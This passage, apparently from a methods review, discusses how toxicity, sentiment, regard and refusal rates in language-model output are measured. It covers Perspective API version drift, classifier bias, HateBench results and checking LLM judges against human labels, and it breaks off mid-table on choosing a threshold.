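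Both of the original measures rise with the number of samples. If a model writes toxic text 2% of the time, whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in k samples is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 2% for one sample, 10% for five and 40% for 25. HELM takes five samples per prompt, so its toxicity probabilities are not comparable with those of Gehman and colleagues. They took 10 samples per prompt for one detoxification method, PPLM, because it was slow, and 25 for the others, which alone would make PPLM look less toxic. Toxic fraction doesn't depend on the number of samples, apart from random variation, and is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter.

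The threshold of 0.5 is a convention. In a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, one commenter suggests starting at 0.7 and says the right value depends on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. A threshold that works for news comments may not work for chatbot answers, so it is better to choose one using labelled responses.

### What raters found after detoxification

The best-known human check is *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). It tested three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic: removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, discarding continuations that a separate BERT classifier marked as toxic, and using PPLM to steer the model's internal activity away from toxic text. Together, the three methods cut the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%.

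They then collected 300 continuations for each setting and had at least three people rate each one. Few continuations from the detoxified models had high Perspective scores, so they oversampled the ones that did and weighted the ratings to compensate. On average, the human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so detoxification had a real effect. For the original model, people were also more likely to rate texts with higher scores as toxic.

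The agreement was poor for high scores. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms, and the problem grew as the researchers combined more methods. Precision falls as true cases become rare, and detoxification removes more of the toxic continuations than of the harmless ones that the classifier mislabels. Welbl and colleagues found that many of the false alarms mentioned identity groups. Once a model's toxicity rate has fallen to 1% or 2%, a further drop may mean only that the model has stopped writing the kinds of harmless sentences that Perspective mislabels as toxic.

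The human ratings were also an imperfect standard. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and is similar to kappa, was only 0.48 across all the models. DeepMind (2021) reported that raters often found sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence and quotations of toxic text ambiguous.

Some errors came from the 20-token limit, which can cut a word in the middle. If "assistance" is cut after three letters, the classifier scores a swear word. Twenty tokens may also be too few for anyone to judge the tone. Agreement between raters and Perspective tended to rise when Welbl and colleagues used longer continuations and removed the unfinished sentence at the end.

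*Whispering Experts* (2024) also checked a detoxification method, AURA, with human raters. Five people compared each pair of continuations, one from the original model and one from the modified model:

| Model | AURA less toxic | Original less toxic | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 12% | 51% |

The paper reports a statistically significant result for both models. However, its statistics match a test, on 100 pairs, of whether the three answers were equally common. For GPT-2 XL, most of the departure from equal frequencies comes from the many ties, and the 28 to 23 split among the other pairs could easily be chance. The advantage for Mistral-7B is much clearer.

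### Later checks on chat models

The largest check on chat models is by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*. They prompted six language models to write about 34 identity groups, both with ordinary requests and with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 responses, of which human annotators labelled 3,641 as hate speech. These approximate counts follow from the precision and recall they report for four of the eight classifiers they tested:

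| Classifier | Hateful responses found | Hateful responses missed | False alarms | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3,160 | 480 | 920 | 52% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 3,120 | 520 | 1,190 | 55% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 2,770 | 870 | 1,240 | 51% |
| TweetHate | 2,940 | 700 | 360 | 42% |
| Human annotators | 3,641 | – | – | 46% |

Perspective and both versions of Detoxify overestimated the rate of hateful responses because they wrongly flagged more responses than they missed. TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, underestimated the rate but made the fewest mistakes. Some of the false alarms may come from a difference in definition, since a rude response that attacks no identity group can count as toxic but is not hate speech.

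Perspective's errors also differed between models. It correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful responses but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 non-hateful responses, so Perspective must have wrongly flagged about 390 of the non-hateful ones. Even if it had found all 321 hateful responses, fewer than half of its flags would have been correct.

Shen and colleagues partly attribute this to swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful responses and 17% of GPT-3.5's. They conclude that classifiers become less effective on newer models. The jailbreaks may be a better explanation than the model's age. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreak prompts produced swearing even in non-hateful responses. Under either explanation, a single false-alarm rate for all models would have been badly wrong here.

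Becker and colleagues rescored the original responses and got almost the same result for Perspective, with a macro F1 of 0.82 in both studies. For Detoxify (Unbiased), macro F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.81. The change might be due to a software update or to different thresholds, since Shen and colleagues had not published theirs. Becker and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on the same responses, which inflates every classifier's score. Perspective's F1 fell quickly on either side of its best threshold, whereas Detoxify's stayed nearly level over a wide range.

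They also collected 16,524 new responses from nine models. GPT-5-mini labelled these, and people checked 900 of them. Its labels matched the human labels in 87.6% of the checked cases. Its most common error was labelling harmless responses as hateful, which it did 58 times, while it labelled 19 hateful responses as harmless. It labelled no responses from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS as hateful, and each of those models refused about 83% of the prompts. People checked 100 responses from each of the two and agreed with every label.

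If those labels are right, any hate speech that a classifier finds in the remaining 631 answers is a false alarm. Perspective wrongly flagged 22% of the non-hateful responses in the original HateBench data. At that rate, it would flag 22% of the answers from two models that produced no hate speech. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low average Perspective scores for most models even under jailbreak prompts, and the differences between such models may also be mostly classifier error.

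*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports a more favourable result for text that models wrote about images. Three of the researchers labelled two samples and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. In one sample, kappa was 0.88 with Perspective as the fourth rater, at a Perspective threshold of 0.3. In the other, it was 0.86 among the three researchers and 0.72 with Perspective included.

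These figures overstate Perspective's agreement with the researchers, because three of the six pairs formed by the four raters contain only researchers. If all four raters flagged a similar share of texts, the second sample implies an average kappa of about 0.58 between Perspective and a researcher. That is respectable, but much lower than the agreement among the researchers.

Other classifiers do not always agree with high toxicity scores. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 210 responses with at least one Perspective score above 0.9 through Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. Llama Guard flagged only 49 of them, and 68 when given Perspective's definitions. After reading the responses, the researchers considered Llama Guard's results questionable, but they did not report how often each tool was right.

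### When the scores change after publication

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without giving users a version number to cite. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Gehman and colleagues had scored the same prompts by September 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

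The newer version was clearly more lenient, but part of the fall may come from how Gehman and colleagues built the dataset. They selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, so the top quarter included many sentences that the 2020 version had scored too high. A new version would lower some of those scores even if it were no more lenient overall. This effect can't explain the whole fall, because it should also have raised some scores in the bottom quarter, and that group grew from 25,000 sentences to 48,600.

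The change affected comparisons between models. HELM had scored 37 models, each when it joined the benchmark, and kept the old scores. In April 2023, when HELM was less than a year old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

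That jump of 12 places came from a small change in toxic fraction, from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar fractions that tiny differences decided their order. With five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, chance makes a toxic fraction near 10% uncertain by at least 0.8 percentage points in either direction. The ranks in the middle of the table were therefore unreliable even before Perspective changed. The models with the lowest toxicity kept roughly the same places.

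Drift is a bigger problem when a paper compares its new scores with older published ones. The UDDIA paper, which introduced a detoxification method in 2022, took its baseline results from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's unchanged continuations a few months after publication, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method can appear to beat an old one only because it was scored with a version of Perspective that gives the same text lower scores.

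Rescoring only the continuations creates another inconsistency, because the prompts keep their scores from the older version. Studies report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and the prompts that still count as toxic under the newer version are those it classifies as toxic with the most confidence. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' results on toxic prompts got worse again. They recommend publishing all generated text with the date of scoring, and rescoring every model together before comparing them. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed control set each time, similar to the anchor responses used to detect changes in an LLM judge.

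### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Developers have also used Perspective to build the models it later scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe three uses that reinforce one another: filtering a model's training data, labeling data to train other classifiers or detoxification methods, and scoring the result.

Suppose a classifier misses polite contempt and flags all swearing, even between friends. Filtering training data with it removes the friendly swearing and keeps the contempt. A model trained on that data will rarely swear but may still write contemptuous text. The same classifier will give the model an excellent score, even though both of the classifier's errors made the model worse.

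Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter training data for one of their methods. Their strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 and left only 22% of the data. This filtering caused harms that a toxicity score would not show. The filtered model became worse at predicting text, by 7% on documents with scores below 0.1 and by 34% on documents with scores of at least 0.5, and the damage was greater for text by and about minority groups.

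Using one classifier to discard toxic continuations and another to score the rest made the evaluation less circular. The filtering classifier was trained on Civil Comments, however, so it was not fully independent of Jigsaw's labels. Human ratings were a better safeguard. They confirmed that toxicity had fallen, so a circular evaluation can still get the direction of a change right, but they also revealed false alarms.

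RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective scores to select sentences for its dataset and to decide which prompts and continuations count as toxic. If Perspective misses a kind of abuse, the benchmark will contain few prompts that provoke it and will not detect it when it occurs.

Switching to LLM judges does not remove the risk. Becker and colleagues tested classifiers against labels assigned by GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI's moderation model came out best on every measure. They suspected this was because both models came from OpenAI. On the human-labelled responses, TweetHate had done slightly better than the moderation model.

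### The case for Perspective, and what can replace it

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) acknowledged many of these weaknesses but still used Perspective. It argued that researchers had tested Perspective extensively and knew its limits well, which made it preferable to newer classifiers with better benchmark results but less scrutiny. Researchers can more easily allow for a bias they know about. Perspective was also free and fast, and its wide use let researchers compare results, at least when the scores came from the same period.

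Hartmann and colleagues accept part of this argument. Jigsaw published model documentation, training data and its own bias tests, so critics could examine Perspective more closely than other commercial tools. They caution that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than its competitors, and cite a study of real-world hate speech in which it performed poorly but still beat academic models. The HateBench results support a similar view, since Perspective was close to the best classifiers overall despite its trouble with GPT-4.

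Familiarity will be a much weaker reason to use Perspective once the service closes, because nobody will be able to add a new model to an old Perspective ranking or check a published score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and Jigsaw's move to other challenges. It offers no help with migration, though it mentions that other tools have taken inspiration from Perspective.

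To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to obtain from the original datasets. A researcher could score the same texts with a new classifier and compare its results with Perspective's. The archive has no scores for new responses, and it contains any errors Perspective made at the time.

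Each obvious replacement has a drawback. Detoxify has fixed weights, but it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and made more errors than Perspective on HateBench. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind its "latest" label can change. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a dated version, which works only while OpenAI keeps that version available. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma accept a written policy, so researchers can define toxicity for their study, but the scores can then also vary with the policy's wording.

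For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated classifier with public weights. To compare results with older models, researchers need those models' original responses, so that one classifier can score everything. For models with very low toxicity rates, researchers can also read everything the classifier flags. If it flags 1% of 5,000 responses, there are 50 to read. Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses can give an idea of how much toxic text the classifier missed.

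## Scoring sentiment and regard

Responses can pass a toxicity check and still describe one group more warmly than another. To detect this, researchers prompt a model about different groups and compare how positive the responses are. Most use a sentiment score, and some use regard, which measures how a text presents the group itself.

### Three kinds of sentiment score

VADER looks up each word in a list of positive and negative ratings and adjusts for negation, punctuation, capital letters and words such as "very". It then adds up the ratings and converts the total, s, into a score between −1 and 1. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), which used VADER on text from language models, gives the formula:

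score = s / √(s² + 15)

Word scores that add up to 2 give a sentiment score of 0.46, a total of 4 gives 0.72 and a total of 10 gives 0.93. Long responses contain more words to add up, so several paragraphs of mildly positive language can score close to 1. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results reduces this effect.

SiEBERT (*siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english*) is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on reviews, posts and other texts. Its only labels are positive and negative, so it has to give one of them even to a neutral explanation of tax law. Other classifiers have a neutral label but were trained on a narrower range of text. *AI in Mental Health* (2025) scored chatbot answers about depression, anxiety and stress with a RoBERTa model trained on about 124 million tweets. Such a model could label a kind answer to a depressed person negative because the answer mentions sadness.

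An NLI model can score the hypothesis "The sentiment of this text is positive". Scoring this hypothesis independently ignores the neutral logit, so a neutral text can get almost any score. Scoring positive, negative and neutral hypotheses against each other is safer. The labels still need checking, because *bart-large-mnli* did poorly on financial news.

### Changing only the group name

*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) developed a widely used method for comparing groups. The method fills a gap in a prompt with different countries, occupations or first names and leaves every other word unchanged. A consistent difference in sentiment must then come from the substituted word, though that word may affect the classifier's score as well as the model's output.

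Their measure compares all the scores, not just the averages. For any threshold between 0 and 1, it takes the share of responses above the threshold for each group and finds the difference, ignoring its sign. The average difference over all thresholds is called the Wasserstein-1 distance:

distance = average over thresholds τ of |share of A's scores above τ − share of B's scores above τ|

If both groups have the same number of responses, there is an easier way to calculate it. Sort each group's scores, pair them in order and average the differences. Here is an invented example with three responses each:

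| | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My friend is a baker" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "My friend is an accountant" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The distance is 0.2, the same as the difference between the averages, because the baker's score is higher in every pair. The two would differ if one group scored 0.1 and 0.9 and the other scored 0.5 twice, since the averages would be equal but the distance would be 0.4.

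Huang and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate 1,000 continuations of each of the baker and accountant prompts. The continuations about bakers were more positive, with a distance of 0.13. For their main experiments, they trained two other models and used ten prompt templates for each kind of name (ten countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names). They reported the average distance between pairs of names (individual fairness) and between each group and all groups combined (group fairness). Lower is fairer on both measures.

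The distance is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two sets of 1,000 responses from the same distribution would differ by about 0.014 on average, and two sets of 50 by about 0.06. The GPT-2 result is well above this noise. A researcher can estimate the noise in their own data by randomly splitting one group's responses in half and measuring the distance between the halves, allowing for their smaller sample size.

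A low distance can also mean that a model ignores the name. Huang and colleagues trained their models to produce similar sentiment for different names. With the strongest version of one method, the share of a news-trained model's continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 1.8%. They therefore measured relevance as well as fairness.

Some differences between responses for different groups are appropriate. A question about cancer screening should get different answers for a man and a woman. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) labels each pair of prompts according to whether the responses should match, should differ or may do either. Different responses are clear evidence of bias only for pairs labeled as ones that should match.

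### What regard measures

Even a perfect sentiment classifier would detect bias poorly, because it scores the tone of a text rather than its attitude to a group. It would rate "Women make lovely secretaries and always brighten up the office" as positive, though the sentence is demeaning, and "Many refugees lost their homes and are still grieving" as negative, though the sentence is sympathetic.

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced regard to capture this difference. It covers both the language a text uses about a group and how the text would make most people perceive that group. They gave these examples, in which XYZ stands for a member of the group:

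| Text | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | Positive | Positive |
| XYZ was a major bully. | Negative | Negative |

Under their labelling instructions, regard changes only when a text gives new information about a person's characteristics. Being murdered by a neighbour is terrible but doesn't change regard. Being fired usually lowers it, since it suggests the person did something wrong, while being laid off usually doesn't.

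To compare the two measures, Sheng and colleagues generated text from prompts such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". They replaced each mention of the group with "XYZ", and three people labelled each of 360 samples for sentiment and regard. They kept the 302 samples that most annotators called positive, negative or neutral. Agreement on these three labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60 for sentiment and 0.67 for regard, so people labelled regard at least as consistently as sentiment.

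They then calculated Spearman correlations separately for prompts about respect ("was known for") and occupation ("worked as"):

| Comparison | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Sentiment is a close substitute for regard when a text describes someone with adjectives, but a weaker one when the text states their job. VADER and a second sentiment tool both scored "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral because the sentence contains no emotional words. VADER's correlations may also be too high, because the researchers used it to choose equal numbers of positive and negative samples, which left out the texts it scored as neutral.

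Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 212 of the labelled samples to create a regard classifier. It matched the human label for 78% of respect texts and 79% of occupation texts, over 20 percentage points better than the other methods they tried. But the test set had only 30 samples, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%.

On GPT-2's output, the regard classifier showed larger gaps in negative scores between demographic groups, such as Black and White people, than VADER did. A biased classifier would also produce larger gaps, so the gaps alone do not prove that regard is the better measure. But the human-labelled samples showed similar trends, which supports the conclusion that sentiment understates this kind of bias.

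The classifier fits chatbot answers less well. It was trained on samples of at most one sentence and 50 tokens, and the researchers had removed samples that most annotators considered mixed. Many chatbot answers about a social group run to several paragraphs and balance praise with criticism. Anyone using the classifier on such answers should score the sentences about the group separately and check a sample by hand.

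### Different instruments, different conclusions

The choice of instrument can decide which group a model appears to favour. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, divided the average score for prompts about women by the average for prompts about men. They did this with two sets of prompts, BOLD's Wikipedia sentences and the simple templates of HONEST, such as "The woman is the most". These are the ratios for GPT-3 continuations of ten tokens:

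| Measure | Tool | BOLD | HONEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment | DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard | Regard classifier | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity | Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity | Perspective | 0.85 | 1.30 |

A ratio above 1 means that text about women is more positive when the metric is sentiment or regard, but more toxic when the metric is toxicity. On BOLD, Detoxify scores GPT-3's text about women as much more toxic than its text about men, while Perspective scores the text about men as more toxic. VADER scores text about women as more positive on BOLD but scores text about women and men almost equally on HONEST.

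The disagreement between the two sentiment tools is less convincing. Akyürek and colleagues describe the DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) as a sentiment classifier, but they link to a question-answering checkpoint. If they used that checkpoint, its scores don't measure sentiment. The same doubt applies to their GPT-2 result, where VADER gave a ratio of 1.03 and DistilBERT gave 0.94. Both ratios are also close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

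The prompts explain some of the other differences. HONEST changes only the person in a fixed template, whereas BOLD uses different Wikipedia sentences for women and men. Akyürek and colleagues scored each prompt together with its continuation, so differences between the Wikipedia sentences affected the ratio regardless of what the model wrote.

When GPT-2 wrote 50 tokens instead of ten, the toxicity ratio on BOLD rose from 1.07 to 1.43, but the sentiment ratio hardly changed. Ratios are also unstable when the second group's average is close to zero, which is common for toxicity and possible for VADER. Subtracting one average from the other avoids this problem.

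Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found similar disagreement on newer models. They ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight tests distinguished between the models, but their rankings agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. The tests had only 12 to 40 items each, so this result rules out strong agreement but not weak.

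BOLD's sentiment score was among the least informative. Its average gap was −0.04, slightly in favour of women, and the models' ranking was not consistent between two halves of its prompts. Yet the same models wrote strongly stereotypical descriptions of people (0.57) and favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified job candidates (−0.37). A sentiment gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups alike.

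Direct comparisons between sentiment tools and people on recent chatbot text are scarce, and they measure different things:

- In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), VADER scores for conversations with robots had a correlation of 0.67 with how much people enjoyed them and 0.56 with their satisfaction. The correlation with interest was only 0.33 and not statistically significant. LLM judges did about as well as VADER on enjoyment and satisfaction, and ranged from 0.34 to 0.67 on interest.
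- *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) took the majority vote of two commercial sentiment services and an LLM judge. The vote matched human labels on 83.5% of 200 sentences, so about one label in six was wrong. The paper reasonably treats its sentiment results as evidence of direction, not exact size.

Changing the scoring tool doesn't always change the conclusion. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) replaced a RoBERTa classifier with VADER and reported that its main findings held. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, reports VADER, regard and an LLM judge side by side, so readers can see whether a finding depends on one tool, although the tools could agree because they share an error.

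### When the classifier is biased

A sentiment classifier may give different scores to two sentences that differ only in the group they name. A study that uses it will then attribute the classifier's bias to the language model.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, showed how common such bias is. They tested 219 entries to a competition on scoring emotion in tweets. Their 8,640 test sentences came from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking", in which only the person and the emotion word changed.

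Of the 36 systems that scored how positive a text was, 22 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men. For race, 29 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names and four to sentences with African American names. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. An average score gap of 0.03 between groups in a language model's responses could therefore come entirely from the classifier.

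Those were mostly older designs, but newer classifiers have the same problem. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the names of people in 8,891 English tweets with common names from different countries, then scored the results with popular RoBERTa-type classifiers trained on tweets. British names increased the number of tweets labelled negative by 5.4%, and Indian names by 7.9%. Names from every country raised this number, probably because the replacement itself made the tweets less natural, so the difference between countries is more meaningful than either figure. With Moroccan names, an emotion classifier labelled 60% more tweets as angry.

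LLM judges can also be biased. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the politician. The answers changed with the name, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Using fictional names reduced the bias but did not remove it.

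A swap test can estimate how much of the score gap between two groups comes from the classifier. Suppose a model's responses about Kenyans average 0.62 and its responses about Canadians average 0.70. The researcher replaces the Kenyan names and nationality words in the first set with Canadian ones and rescores it. If the average rises to 0.65, the classifier accounts for 0.03 of the 0.08 gap. The researcher should also make the opposite swap, because the effect may depend on the text. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* uses a similar swap to test reward models, which score responses during training.

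Another option is to replace all group names with a neutral placeholder before scoring. This works well for short templates, but longer responses may still identify the group through places, clothing or religious practices. Huang and colleagues included a simple word list because word lists avoid some learned associations. Its score is the number of positive words divided by the total number of positive and negative words. It was less accurate than a BERT classifier on film reviews, at 69.6% compared with 92.7%. On 100 sentences from their language model, its correlation with human ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for BERT and 0.75 for Google's sentiment service.

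A different bias affects studies in which a model writes in the voice of men and women. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and LLMs on 1.7 million social media posts whose writers had labelled their own mood. All three types of method made more errors on posts by men. Human labels are an imperfect check for this bias, because in a separate dataset the annotators' majority label was wrong for 23.4% of texts by men and 18.2% of texts by women.

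### When every answer is polite

Chatbots often open with praise for the question and close with an offer of more help. These courtesies add positive words to every response and can hide a difference between groups. In this invented example, the main text about group A has a VADER total of −2, the text about group B has a total of 2, and the courtesies add 8 to each:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
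|---|---|---|---|
| Score without courtesies | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Score with courtesies | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The model's description of the groups is the same in both rows, but the gap shrinks by about 90%. A two-label classifier has a similar problem if it rates every polite answer as almost certainly positive.

Leidinger and Rogers's results fit this pattern. Without a system prompt, six of their seven chat models scored 83 to 91 out of 100 for sentiment but only 22 to 41 for regard. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the regard figure is the average score for the positive class, so neutral text lowers it too. Even so, the sentiment scores do little to distinguish between models.

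When Leidinger and Rogers removed the chat templates, so that the models just continued the text, sentiment fell to between 43 and 58 for those six models. The seventh, Falcon, rose from 48 to 51. Politeness probably explains only part of the fall, because the six models also wrote far more toxic responses. Llama-2, for example, went from one to 136.

The size of the effect varies between models. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored individual sentences with VADER and found averages of 0.135 for human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o. Sentiment comparisons between chatbots can therefore reflect their usual tone as much as their treatment of any group.

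*Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) warns that highly positive text about marginalised groups may be overcorrection, and that evasive answers also distort sentiment scores. To reduce the effect of tone, researchers can remove opening and closing courtesies, score only the sentences that discuss the group, and compare the share of negative sentences as well as the average score. They should apply the same rules to every group and keep the original scores, since politeness towards only some groups is also bias.

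## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting the rate

To measure a judge's accuracy in a new study, people need to label a sample of that study's own responses. Researchers can then use the same labels to adjust the judge's rate to account for its errors.

### Writing the rule and drawing the sample

The first step is to write a labelling rule. For refusals, the rule has to specify how to label cases on which definitions differ, such as clarifying questions, deflections, and disclaimers followed by help, ideally with an example of each. It helps if two people try the rule on 20 or 30 responses, discuss where they disagree and revise it before the real labelling starts. Those practice responses shouldn't count towards the final figures.

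An LLM judge can use the same rule in its prompt. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) did this to study how 14 models respond to users who dispute an answer. An NLI judge uses a one-sentence hypothesis instead, and the human labels show how well that hypothesis approximates the full rule.

The sample should include responses from every model, both those the judge flagged and those it did not. Labelling only flagged responses gives the judge's precision but not the number of refusals it missed. When refusals are rare, a random sample contains too few of them, so researchers often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. The results then need reweighting to describe the whole dataset.

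Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label 200 from each group:

| | Responses labelled | Refusals among them | Responses each one stands for | Estimated refusals in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 10 | 45 | 450 |

In the labelled sample, the judge flagged 180 of 190 refusals, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. In the whole dataset, it flagged an estimated 900 of 1,350 refusals, or 67%. Specificity is 90% in the sample and an estimated 99% in the whole dataset. The estimated refusal rate is 13.5%, compared with the 10% that the judge flagged.

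Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten refusals in the unflagged group, because each stands for 45 responses. One refusal more or fewer would change the estimated rate by almost half a percentage point. Any extra labels should therefore go to unflagged responses.

### Labelling blind and measuring agreement

Two people should label the responses without seeing the judge's labels, each other's labels or the names of the models. Someone who sees the judge's label may accept it in doubtful cases, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

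Labelling everything twice is expensive, so Alnasser and colleagues had one expert label 320 responses and a second expert label 100 of them. They then compared the first expert's labels with those of their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and with the second expert's:

| What the label describes | Judge and person: agreement | Judge and person: kappa | Two people: agreement | Two people: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
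| Whether the model apologised | 97.2% | 0.94 | 97.0% | 0.91 |
| Whether it validated or resisted the user | 86.9% | 0.72 | 89.0% | 0.69 |
| Whose authority it relied on | 91.2% | 0.78 | 82.0% | 0.56 |
| What support it offered | 79.7% | 0.67 | 70.0% | 0.52 |
| Whether it kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim | 70.9% | 0.52 | 69.0% | 0.54 |

The kappa of 0.52 on the last question is close to the two people's own kappa, which was only 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels. When they merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67.

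Ambiguous responses are only part of the explanation. If they were the main problem, the judge should have done well on responses where the two experts agreed about the claim, but it matched them on only 44.9% of these, compared with 84% to 96% on the other questions. Merging the labels raised the match to 85.2%, so the judge seems to have had particular trouble telling how far a model had retreated. A judge can therefore have a similar kappa to people and still make errors that they don't.

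The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The phrase list and NLI model that Leidinger and Rogers compared agreed on 76.93% of responses, with a kappa of 0.44. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind those figures:

chance agreement = (0.7693 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.59

The two judges' average refusal rates, 30.5% and 28.2%, lead to the same answer. If the judges labelled responses independently at those rates, they would both label 8.6% of responses as refusals (0.305 × 0.282) and 49.9% as non-refusals (0.695 × 0.718), so they would agree on about 59%. Their actual agreement is 44% of the way from 59% to 100%.

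Chance agreement depends on how often each judge labels a response a refusal, so the same 76.93% agreement can produce very different kappas. Kappa would be 0.54 if both judges flagged half the responses, but only 0.10 if both flagged 15%. Kappas from datasets with different refusal rates are therefore hard to compare, so a paper should also report sensitivity and specificity.

### Choosing a threshold

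Before choosing a threshold, the researcher should divide the labelled responses into two parts, keeping all responses to the same prompt in the same part. The researcher uses the first part to choose the threshold and, if the judge is an NLI model, the hypothesis wording. Once those choices are final, the researcher measures the judge's errors on the second part, because results from the first would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

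For estimating a rate, a sensible choice is the threshold with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags refusals and other responses equally often. Here is an invented judge at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Reported rate if 10% are refusals | Reported rate if 50% are refusals |
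|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 80% | 0.75 | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 95% | 0.80 | 13.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 99% | 0.64 | 7.4% | 33.0% |

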